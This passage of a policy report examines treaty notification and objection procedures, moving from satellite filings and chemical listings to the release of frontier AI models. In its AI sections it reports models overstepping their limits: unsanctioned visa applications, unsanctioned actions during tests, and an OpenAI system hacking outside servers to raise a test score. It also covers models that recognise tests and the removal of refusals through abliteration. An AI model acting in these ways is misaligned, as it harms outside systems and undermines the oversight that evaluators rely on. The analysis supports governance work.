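Some governments also didn't pay their filing fees. In 2002 the members agreed that the ITU should cancel a filing if the fee didn't arrive on time, starting on 1 August 2003. This rule probably mattered more than the size of the fees, which are tiny next to the price of a satellite. In July 2025, ITU's *Cost recovery invoices for satellite networks filings* listed overdue bills including one for 570 Swiss francs and one for 57,920. Nigeria owed the larger one, and Nepal was also on the list. A fee high enough to bother a rich country's satellite industry could keep a poor country out altogether.

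Deadlines have been the strongest remedy. The 1997 conference shortened the time a government has to bring a satellite into use, and a filing now lapses if nothing is operating after seven years. Nobody has to prove that the government never meant to launch, which would be nearly impossible. The ITU's regulations board has refused some operators' requests for more time, according to Advanced Television's *ITU toughens up on late satellites*. Operators got round the deadline by moving one satellite between positions to keep several filings valid, so since 2012 a satellite has had to stay in place for 90 days to count.

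The problem has since moved to large constellations in low orbits. One working satellite used to be enough to secure a filing for thousands. Rules from 2019 require a tenth of the constellation to be in orbit within two years after the seven-year deadline, half within five and all of it within seven. Even so, Rwanda filed in 2021 for more than 300,000 satellites, and a government can still hold such a claim for years before the first deadline.

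In 2025 ITU members discussed charging more for very large filings. The ITU published an American proposal to raise the fee per unit but cap the total, so that no bill would reach several hundred thousand francs. For a constellation of 30,000 satellites, even a bill of 300,000 francs would be only ten francs per satellite.

### Chrysotile and the Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention, which has 167 parties, keeps a list of hazardous chemicals. Listing a chemical doesn't ban it, but exporting countries must respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it. A chemical becomes a candidate when countries in two regions have banned or severely restricted it. An expert committee reviews their evidence and recommends a listing, but the conference of the parties has to agree by consensus.

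Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes cancer, and builders in many countries still use it in cement sheets and roofing. In 2006 the conference agreed that it met the criteria for listing, but the parties have never listed it. Insurance Journal (2011) named Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam among the countries that objected in 2011. Canada dropped its opposition in 2012, after its last mines had closed, and later banned asbestos domestically. Listing requires consensus, so the remaining objectors could still block it.

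At the latest conference, in May 2025, six countries opposed the listing and the parties put it off again. *Outcomes of the Triple Conference of the Parties to the Chemical Conventions* (2025), by the environmental group HEJSupport, counts this as the tenth failure. Kazakhstan, a large producer, also proposed removing from the agenda any item the parties hadn't settled after three ordinary meetings. This would have let a country block a listing permanently by objecting at three meetings. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate. The next attempt is due in Panama City, tentatively from 19 to 30 April 2027.

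The commercial motives for blocking listings are fairly open. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that eight listings are still blocked, almost all of them by producing countries. Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos* reports that Uruguay and Venezuela objected to listing paraquat because doing so would hinder trade.

The UN's code on pesticides treats a listed pesticide as highly hazardous. Argentina, one of the objectors, argues that private certifiers read a listing as a ban, which shuts its farmers out of some markets. But in the Rotterdam Convention (2025) draft report, one delegate cites a study that found no conclusive evidence that listing affects the price of certain pesticides or trade in them. Observers added that the main certifiers had classed the disputed chemicals as hazardous without waiting for a listing. It is also hard to call it a defect in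 a warning procedure if buyers who learn that a product is dangerous buy less of it.

Supporters of listing have tried for years to replace consensus with voting. In 2019, 13 parties, including Russia and Zimbabwe, defended consensus, according to *The Rotterdam Convention 2019* (2019) by the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group. In 2023, 14 countries instead proposed a second list for chemicals that the experts had recommended but the conference had failed to agree on. The parties would first seek consensus on each chemical and, if that failed, add it by a three-quarters majority. Only countries that ratified the new list would have to follow it.

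The fight over this proposal took up much of the conference. Delegates spent two days arguing about who should chair the working group. On the last day Nigeria called for a vote, and Russia twice challenged the president's decision to hold one. Each challenge required a secret ballot, and the president won with 90 and then 95 of 141 votes. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) reports that 92 of 132 parties then voted for the proposal. That was 70 percent, short of the 75 percent needed to amend the convention.

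Forty countries voted no, far more than have opposed listing chrysotile at any recent conference. Some had legal objections. China argued that the proposal amounted to changing the existing list, which requires consensus, and Russia and Saudi Arabia said the sponsors had altered it too late. Other countries may have wanted to keep a veto in case a chemical of their own came up for listing. The United States isn't a party, but its observer also spoke against the change. The conference's rules of procedure still don't settle whether parties can vote on the main list, and in 2025 the parties postponed that decision too.

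The Stockholm Convention, a related treaty that eliminates long-lasting pollutants, lets parties vote as a last resort. Its parties listed all three chemicals their experts recommended in 2023 and three more in 2025, including the pesticide chlorpyrifos, which the Rotterdam parties failed to list a few days later. But countries argue over exemptions instead. They asked for so many in 2025 that one delegate complained they had "bypassed rigorous review" by the experts. The experts also depend on what industry tells them. Airlines had said they were already replacing UV-328, an additive in some sealing tapes. After the ban it turned up in products affecting nearly 4,000 aircraft, and in 2025 the parties reopened a listing for the first time to allow it.

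### Methyl bromide

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, put the burden on countries seeking exemptions. Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Rich countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for quarantine treatment of traded goods and for "critical" uses that the parties approved.

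A country asking for a critical use had to show that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative, and that losing the gas would significantly disrupt the market. A committee of specialists reviewed the request, and the parties then decided how much to allow for each year. In 2003 more than a dozen countries applied. The parties couldn't agree on the amounts that November, so they held an extra meeting in March 2004.

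The United States made by far the largest requests. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information* gives them as percentages of the country's baseline. The tonnages below are those percentages multiplied by the baseline of about 25,500 tonnes, so they are approximate.

| Year | Requested | Approved | Approved, in tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39% | 37% | 9,400 |
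| 2006 | 35% | 32% | 8,200 |
| 2007 | 29% | 26% | 6,600 |
| 2008 | 23% | 21% | 5,400 |
| 2009 | 19.5% | 16.7% | 4,300 |
| 2010 | 13.4% | 12.7% | 3,200 |
| 2011 | 9.4% | 8.1% | 2,100 |
| 2012 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 1,000 |
| 2013 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 600 |

American use fell by more than 90 percent, but nearly all of the decline came from smaller requests rather than cuts by the panel and the parties. Over the nine years in the table, they approved about 91 percent of what the United States asked for. A government that expects to lose a tenth of its request can also ask for a tenth more to make up for it.

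The yearly review probably helped to shrink the exemptions. Growers had to argue every year that they still had no alternative, while the alternatives improved and other countries' farmers switched. The panel's working rules, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, also made it risky to say too little, because the panel had to mark a request "unable to assess" if the country didn't supply enough information. It is hard to know how much of the decline would have happened anyway, since no comparable country faced the ban without the review.

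The most bitter argument was over stockpiles. American companies still held thousands of tonnes from before the ban, and environmental groups asked why the country needed to make more. For 2005 the parties allowed use equal to 37 percent of the baseline but new production of only 30 percent, so the rest had to come from stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, sued the EPA, arguing that its rules allowed more new production than the parties' decisions did. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected the case, holding that the parties' decisions were international commitments but not law that American courts could enforce.

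The parties also required countries to report their stocks. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Reporting accounting framework for critical uses of methyl bromide* is a yearly form that records how much a country was allowed, made, imported and used, and how much it had left at the start and end of the year. Other governments could at least use these figures to see when a country asked for new gas while it still had old stock.

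None of this stopped relabelling. Quarantine use has no cap, and the United States has classed some fumigation of nursery soil as quarantine. Australia and Canada instead applied for critical-use exemptions for similar treatment of strawberry plants. American exemption requests ended with 2016, but the panel was still evaluating a few from other countries in 2024.

### Comparing the remedies

Independent technical review is the most common remedy, but its effect depends on what happens when governments disagree with the experts. The Montreal Protocol and the Rotterdam Convention both have competent expert panels, and under both a few determined countries can delay a decision. Under the Montreal Protocol, an applicant got no exemption unless the parties agreed, so delay hurt the country that wanted to use the dangerous product. Under the Rotterdam Convention, the exporter can keep selling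 without the warning procedure until the parties agree, so delay hurts the people exposed to the product. Under the EU's rules for GM crops, as under the Montreal Protocol, nothing was approved until somebody decided, so objectors gained from delay.

A filing fee discourages junk filings, but only the ITU has tested one on governments, and its members kept it low. A fee would not stop the other five tactics. It might also encourage governments not to notify at all, unless notifying gets them something they want, as an ITU filing does.

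Automatic sanctions work when the sanctioning body controls something the offender needs. The ITU can cancel a place in the queue, and EU courts can make a law unenforceable. Neither sanction requires governments to vote to punish one another, which they are reluctant to do. For example, in 2025 members of the Basel Convention adopted a rule that would have let a committee recommend punitive measures against countries that hadn't reported for more than five years. Latin American, African and Arab countries objected within days, and the conference softened the text. Offenders are also hard to sanction once they have what they want, as Uruguay did with its pulp mill and Poland with its coal mine.

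Voting stops a single member from blocking a decision if the threshold is within reach, as it was for EU privacy regulators but not for GM crops. It is easier to include voting when a treaty is written than to add it later. The Rotterdam Convention's founders could have included it in 1998, but adding it now takes three-quarters of the parties, and the countries that benefit from the veto can vote on the change.

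None of these remedies has fixed failures to notify where no formal decision was made, because a court can't refuse to apply a rule that doesn't exist. Relabelling has also continued despite every attempt to stop it, because exporters can work around each new definition. Commercial objections are a little easier to limit. Listing the permitted grounds doesn't remove the motive, and a government that wants to protect its exporters can usually cite some scientific doubt. But weak objections probably become rarer where they usually fail, as they do among EU medicines regulators.

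## What would states have to notify about a frontier model, and could others check it?

The obvious time to warn other states about a satellite is before the launch, and the obvious time for a pulp mill is before the permit. But a frontier model can start doing harm at several stages, so a treaty would have to specify which stages require a state to notify others.

### When a notice would be due

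| Event | What the developer can still undo | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Everything, unless someone steals the model | The developer, and often its cloud provider |
| Use inside the company | Access, but not what the model has already done to outside systems | Staff, and sometimes a government tester |
| Public access | Access, but not harm done or answers that rivals have collected | Everyone |
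| Major upgrade | The change, if the developer keeps the old version | The developer, and users who notice |
| Open-weight release | Nothing | Everyone |

Notice at the start of a training run gives other states the most time but the least information, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Even so, the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its training run reaching the Act's computing threshold, or of learning that it will.

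Internal use begins when staff put a model to work, often on building the next one. Outsiders learn about it late. An Anthropic model still in testing submitted a visa application through the US State Department's public form in May 2026 and 19 more in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The department had processed none of the applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the case led to the first action of the White House's AI task force. Since 9 October, American developers have had to report such incidents and fix the cause, but the task force named no penalty.

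Testing can cause the same trouble. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems and people in ten of its own test runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. A notice due only at public release would come after the testing stage, when these actions happened.

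A few rules and proposals do cover companies' internal use of AI. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, normally every three months. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies also tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) describes in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

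Most existing rules apply when a model becomes public, and some give outsiders no warning. A Californian developer can publish its report on a new model on the day it releases the model. Selected companies also sometimes get a model before the public does. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported in July that the Trump administration was choosing those companies for new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A treaty should probably count this early access as a release. Otherwise, a state could let hundreds of firms use a model without telling anyone abroad.

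Developers change their models too often for other states to review every upgrade. A new notice makes sense when the developer has weakened the model's safeguards, added a lot of training, or given the model new ways to act, such as control of a user's computer.

Notice of an open-weight release is useful only before the weights are published. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November, acknowledges the danger of "abliteration", altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. But it doesn't oblige anyone to warn others before publishing weights. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

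### Computing power, test results or the developer's own finding

All of these events need a threshold, because nobody wants a notice about every spam filter.

| Rule | Threshold | Who decides whether a model crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | The developer's count; the Commission can also designate a model |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | The developer's count |
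| US Executive Order 14409 | A classified level of hacking ability | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| OpenAI's safety framework, April 2025 version | Among others, real help to a novice making a known biological or chemical weapon | OpenAI |

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Developers can count and forecast operations. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ a second, so the run passes the EU's threshold after about three days and California's after about a month.

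Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, though. Outside estimates put the model underlying DeepSeek's R1 at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds. The threshold also determines which countries would take part. The same mapping study puts France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below 10²⁶, so under California's threshold neither country would have had a model to notify by mid-2026.

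Test results are closer to what other states worry about, but a threshold based on them has to be public, and the American one isn't. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA director uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outsider to catch errors. It recommends that research centres that don't depend on developers' money do the assessing. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the government finalised its testing framework in August and still hadn't published it on 10 September. If a treaty used this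 threshold and no notice arrived, Osmark couldn't tell whether the model was below the threshold or the United States had broken its promise.

A developer's own finding draws on the best information but is also the easiest to skew. OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. California accepts some of this risk. Companies there design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach as a way to collect evidence while the technology changes too fast for fixed rules, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

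### The finding that nobody makes

If notice depends on a finding of risk, a state or company can avoid the duty by never making the finding. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar loophole in a proposal about autonomous cyber weapons. A government would have to tell a parliamentary oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising such a weapon, but only if it had established internally who is responsible for the weapon, up to the commander. A government that never completed this step could withhold notice without breaking any rule.

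Malik and colleagues call this "withheld establishment" and concede that nothing in the notification requirement can fix it. They would instead attach the duty to authorisation, since somebody has to authorise a weapon before anyone can use it.

Executive Order 14409 has the same weakness. Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies as a covered frontier model, but the scheme is voluntary, so a model may never be classified as one if its developer doesn't ask. The International Court of Justice's sequence for projects near a border also has this weakness, because assessment comes before notice.

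The remedy needs some adjustment for AI because the American order rules out any mandatory licence, so there is no authorisation to which a duty to notify could be attached. The trigger would have to be an action by the developer: starting a training run above a published size, giving the model to staff outside the team that built it, giving the first outside user access, or publishing the weights. Test results could then determine how much detail the notice needs and how long other states get to study it.

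Each event would also need its own notice. Malik and colleagues point out that American law requires the Defense Department to report certain sensitive operations to Congress within 48 hours but covers its cyber operations in a quarterly briefing, which can't show individual decisions. California's quarterly summaries of internal use have the same drawback, since a company could finish a model, use it and release it between two summaries.

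### What the notice would contain

Suppose Tarvia, the country with the copper mine, also hosts an AI developer that wants to release a model called Heron. Tarvia's notice to Osmark and the other members might look like this.

| Part | Invented entry | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Training ended on 2 March after 3 × 10²⁶ operations; fingerprint of the weights attached | All of it |
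| Capability results | Heron broke into 14 of 40 test networks without help | The score, but not the networks or the methods |
| Safeguards tested | Outside testers got forbidden answers in 6 of 500 attempts | The rate, but not the wording that worked |
| Remaining risks | Heron sometimes recognised that it was in a test, so the results may understate its abilities | A summary |
| Release plan | Paying customers from 15 April; no publication of weights | All of it, once the company has announced the date |
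| Incidents | During testing, Heron logged in to a real company's server | All of it, once the company has closed the gap |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file of weights. Any change to the file produces a different code. Publishing the code is safe because nobody can work back from it to the model.

The reasons for secrecy in the middle rows come from Canada's AI safety institute. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but to withhold test material on weapons and hacking, as well as techniques for defeating safeguards. Criminals could use these details, and later models might train on published test questions and then score well without having the ability being tested.

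The Paris Declaration would support the public part of the notice. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that might include test protocols and results.

The confidential half has to be more than a summary. In Malik and colleagues' proposal, the government confirms that its review took place and describes the weapon's targets and foreseeable side effects, but keeps the evidence. The committee could check this limited notice by questioning the technical staff behind the review in closed session, since it is harder for several people to keep up a false account under questioning than to write a false summary. Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of this idea, but Osmark could reasonably ask for a similar right to question Heron's testers.

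Incidents need a low reporting threshold. A comparison of the Californian and EU rules, cited in the mapping study, found that they provide no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report, and don't require reporting of near misses. Under such rules, the twenty unprocessed visa applications might well not count as serious or reportable, though they were a useful warning.

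### Government testers and their access

Most governments couldn't check Heron's results themselves. Those with the best chance belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China isn't a member. The network was formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and Britain became its coordinator when the name changed, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

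Its members work on making results comparable. Britain, Singapore and Japan led a joint exercise on testing AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information, which the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes. In July 2026 the network finished its first guide to good practice. Among other things, it covers how to get the best performance from a model, since a tester who prompts a model badly will underestimate what it can do. With common methods, Osmark could at least tell what "14 of 40" means, but the network gives its members no right to see anyone's model.

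A state's access to a frontier model depends on the developer and, as Britain found in September 2026, on the developer's government. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Britain's AISI had usually tested such models before release, but this time the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold them from the British until American agencies had tested them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The White House wanted to secure American systems first, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). It had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026), but by then the public had been using the models for almost three weeks.

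Britain is a close ally and has one of the most experienced testing institutes, so a country like Osmark should expect less access. A treaty would need to guarantee at least one foreign institute access for a fixed number of days and bar the host government from postponing it.

Private auditors may fill part of the gap. Six American companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House on 29 September, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. A notice could include an auditor's report, though other states might trust the report less because the developer pays for it.

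Good access also doesn't guarantee good results. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways in which current oversight methods could stop working. One is models' growing ability to recognise tests, which is already visible. Another would arise if models reasoned internally instead of in text that people can read. Heron's notice should therefore explain how the testers checked for these problems, and its results would need an expiry date.

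### Is it the same model?

Even if the test results are right, Tarvia's developer might release a different model from the one the testers saw. If the developer published Heron's weights, anyone could compare the fingerprint of the published file with the one in the notice. A closed model is harder to check because outsiders can't see the file on the company's computers. A foreign institute could ask the public version a secret set of questions and compare its answers with those from the test. This would catch a crude swap but probably miss a subtle one.

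In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for stronger methods, and distinguish between checking what a state has declared and finding what it hasn't, such as a hidden data centre. Security features in AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use could eventually show which model a data centre was training or running. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade these methods until researchers make substantial progress.

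Whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work are available much sooner but are less certain. A whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many people know about a deception and how loyal they are. The Paris Declaration commits governments to offering whistleblowers confidential channels. These methods may be enough at first to check a notice, because hundreds of a developer's employees would know if the company had released a different model from the one it described.

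### How many days are there?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. The six months that Osmark had to study the mine would have fitted into that gap. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI gave some testers only days to test its models. Outsiders can't work out the time between training and release for most recent models, because developers seldom publish the date they finished training. That date is also hard to pin down, since developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release.

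Executive Order 14409 is the best evidence of what American developers and their government will now accept. It lets the government have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other selected partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted a limit of 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

| Procedure | Time to examine a plan |
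|---|---|
| Watercourses Convention | 6 months, extendable by 6 |
| Antarctic environmental protocol | 90 days for comments |
| EU notification of national rules | 3 months |
| WTO agreement on product rules | 60 days, recommended |
| EU privacy decisions | 4 weeks |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days, voluntary, for one government |

Only the privacy regulators work at close to the speed of the American order, and they receive a fellow regulator's finished investigation, whereas testers of a new model would have to produce much of the evidence themselves. France's institute recommends that testers with little time first decide which results would change a decision, then run light tests to see where deeper ones are worthwhile.

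Other states would gain more time if notice came in two parts. Training Heron with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would take 87 days on the 100,000 chips described above. Tarvia would send the first part when training began, around 5 December, with the model's expected size and the planned tests and safeguards. The test results would follow on 16 March, 30 days before the release on 15 April. By the release, Osmark would have known about Heron for 131 days, longer than the EU's three months, and the developer would have waited only for the last 30.

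The first part would have to stay confidential between governments, because the size and date of a training run are valuable to competitors. Even then, some host states would refuse to share them with a rival. Thirty days seems short for an open-weight release, because nobody can reverse it. Three months would be easier to defend.

Splitting the notice is much less useful for upgrades. A few days of extra training can noticeably change what a model can do, so the first part would arrive only days before the results.

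## Who should be able to object, and what should an objection do?

Osmark gains little from 30 days with Heron's test results if an objection has no effect. Existing procedures give an objection one of four strengths, and each tends to fail in its own way.

| Strength | What the host state must do | Precedent | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published comment | Consider it, at most | WTO comments and trade concerns | Countries repeat the same complaint for years |
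| Duty to reply | Answer in writing by a deadline | The EU AI Office's replies to national regulators | A late or empty answer |
| Short standstill | Hold the release for some weeks | Detailed opinions on draft laws in the EU | Countries object just to cause delay |
| Binding ruling | Obey | Votes among EU privacy regulators | Lawsuits, deadlock or defiance |

Any country has the means to comment, even one with no testers of its own. Comments on AI deployments might achieve more than comments at the WTO do, because they would reach customers as well as ministries. For example, a bank that learns how Osmark's testers got forbidden answers out of Heron can decide to wait before using it.

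A duty to reply puts Tarvia's reasons on record. The deadline has to be days, since the four months that the AI Office gets is longer than Heron's standstill. The treaty should also hold the release until the reply arrives, so that Tarvia can't answer too late to matter.

A longer standstill gives the developer time to fix a fault. But it also benefits competitors financially, which weaker objections don't, so one country shouldn't be able to impose it alone.

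The power to issue binding rulings can stop a release, so it is open to abuse. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how the US government gained something close to this power in June 2026. The government put export controls on two Anthropic models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small preview at the government's request. The broad launch was approved on 8 July. The think tank warns that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. It wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with disclosure and a right to go to court. An international body with binding powers would need at least the same limits.

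Every member should probably be able to comment and demand a reply, but a standstill should require several objections. Binding rulings are easiest to justify for open-weight releases, because nobody can take them back.

### Grounds

Objections should be limited to serious cross-border harm from cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's instructions and the developer can't reliably stop it. Testers can look for all three before release, though with varying success. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers the danger from cyberattacks proven and expects that biological risks may soon follow, and risks from models acting on their own not long after.

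One of the 2026 escapes from testing would have met two of the grounds. An OpenAI system trying to improve its score on a hacking test broke into Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its training.

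"Serious" also needs a numerical threshold. CSIS found that American bills generally define a catastrophic risk as 50 to 100 deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage, while the EU's definition is broader.

Allowing objections on economic grounds would overwhelm the system, because such grounds are easy to prove. Almost any good model threatens jobs or the software industry in some country, and that country's government could provide honest evidence of this every time. Requiring evidence would therefore filter out very few objections.

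If countries could object on cultural grounds, the strictest member could hold up a release everywhere, because countries disagree about blasphemy, insults to rulers and pornography. A government can deal with most such content by blocking the product at home, as Indonesia did with Grok. According to an article in Just Security, an online law journal, Indonesia could not compel action elsewhere. This limit matters when a user abroad makes a sexualised picture of an Indonesian woman, but a shared ban on such pictures would help her more than an objection to a whole model.

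Concentration of power is a serious worry but a poor ground for objection. At a UN Security Council meeting in September, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio named it as a major threat alongside misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Every frontier model adds to its developer's power, and no test shows when that power has become too great, so any state could cite this ground against any release.

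Even with a list of permitted grounds for objection, governments will still present commercial complaints as security ones. As with EU medicines, such a list only works if weak objections usually fail, so an objection to an AI model should include a test that others can repeat.

### How many objections should it take?

A model available online can affect any country, whereas a mine mostly affects nearby ones, so every member should be able to object. It is harder to decide how many members must object before Tarvia has to wait.

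*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses decisions that any member of a group can take alone. If each member judges honestly but sometimes wrongly, the most optimistic one acts, even when the rest are right to hold back. AI releases work this way when no procedure lets other states object. If any member can block the others, the most pessimistic one decides. A treaty that gave every state a veto would therefore replace the risk of harmful releases with the risk of blocking beneficial ones.

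If each of *N* states errs with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that 25 states assess each model, and that each state wrongly objects to a safe model 5 percent of the time and spots a dangerous one 30 percent of the time.

| Objections needed | Safe model held up | Dangerous model held up |
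|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 13% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 91% |
| 13 (a majority) | Almost never | 2% |

Requiring a majority of states to object before a model is held up would let nearly every dangerous model through, because most states would miss the danger. A threshold of three or five objections looks much better, and the choice between them depends on how common dangerous models are. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, only about 7 percent of the models held up by three or more objections would be dangerous, compared with 56 percent of those held up by five or more.

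These figures assume that the states judge independently, and they probably wouldn't. Most governments can't test a frontier model, so they would rely on someone else's results. If all 25 used the same report and drew the same conclusion from it, they would behave like a single state.

| Where the 25 states get their evidence | Safe model held up | Dangerous model held up |
|---|---|---|
| Each does its own tests | 13% | 99% |
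| Five institutes, each advising five states | 23% | 83% |
| One shared report | 5% | 30% |

All three rows use a quorum of three states. The last is the most worrying, because 25 signatures would look like strong agreement even though the chance of catching a dangerous model had fallen to 30 percent. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the unpublished American testing framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, other states might have to rely on American test results.

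The quorum should therefore count institutes as well as states. If objections had to rest on findings from at least two of the five institutes, 2 percent of safe models would be held up, but only 47 percent of dangerous ones. If each institute spotted 60 percent of dangerous models instead of 30, the rule would catch 91 percent of them. Money spent on testers would do more good here than money spent on recruiting members. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks for countries in all regions to have access to trusted evaluation, which would help if it meant several institutes and not one.

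Bostrom and his colleagues suggest sharing data and reasoning as a first remedy for the unilateralist's curse. This corrects honest mistakes, but it also spreads one institute's mistake to the others. To limit this, each institute could record its own finding before seeing the others'.

There is also a case against deferring too much to the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who acted without general consent have often been right, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. That is a good reason to let a single state publish a comment and get a reply, even if it can't impose a delay.

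### Who settles what remains

If Tarvia and the objectors can't agree, someone else has to decide. A vote of all members could deadlock, as EU countries did over GM crops, and a court would take years. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a joint emergency response that could suspend risky experiments or halt a deployment, modelled on the World Health Organization's Emergency Committee. That committee is fast, but it only advises the director-general, and governments are free to ignore the director-general's recommendations. A body that could halt a deployment would need much more power.

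A small technical panel seems the best option for ruling on objections. It could have five testers from countries that neither host the developer nor objected, and two weeks to rule by simple majority. The United States and China, which have most of the developers, should keep the right to object because they also have much of the expertise. But at least one objecting country should have no competing model.

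The treaty also has to specify what happens if the panel misses its deadline. Deployment of a hosted model, which stays on the developer's computers, could go ahead, but publication of weights should wait for the panel's decision because it can't be reversed.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Waiting doesn't make a model safer by itself. A standstill pays if

chance of danger × chance that the delay leads to a fix × harm > cost of waiting.

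Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous and a delay has a 30 percent chance of leading to a fix. Waiting four weeks at 200 million dollars a week costs 800 million dollars. The delay is then worthwhile only if the harm would exceed 800 million divided by 0.003, or about 267 billion dollars.

| What changes | Harm must exceed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $267 billion |
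| Chance of danger is 5% | $53 billion |
| Chance of a fix is 5% | $1.6 trillion |
| Standstill lasts two weeks, with the same chance of a fix | $133 billion |
| Waiting costs $1 billion a week | $1.3 trillion |
| At least three states have objected independently | $37 billion |
| At least five states have objected independently | $5 billion |

The last two rows, which use the 7 and 56 percent from the quorum example, show why a standstill should follow objections instead of applying at full length to every release. American officials estimated that NotPetya, a cyberattack in 2017, caused about 10 billion dollars in damage. Damage on that scale would not justify a four-week delay at the starting odds, but it would after five independent objections. A pandemic can cost trillions, so a credible sign that a model helps people make one justifies waiting even at a 1 percent chance.

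By the same arithmetic, the billion-dollar harm threshold in American bills is too low for a four-week standstill, though it would be reasonable for a comment. A 30 percent chance of preventing a billion dollars of harm is worth $300 million, which is less than the wait costs, even if the harm would otherwise be certain.

When weighing a delay, people are most likely to misjudge the chance that it will lead to a fix. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that in late November 2026 Anthropic was holding back the general release of new models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block harmful requests. A delay to repair a specific fault has a fair chance of working. If an objector can only say that the model seems too capable, four more weeks will probably change nothing. So an objection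 should state what would resolve it.

### Heron, hosted and published

Suppose the 25 members have agreed that three objections, based on findings from two institutes, delay a hosted release by up to four weeks. Tarvia sends Heron's test results on 16 March, and the developer plans to open Heron to paying customers on 15 April.

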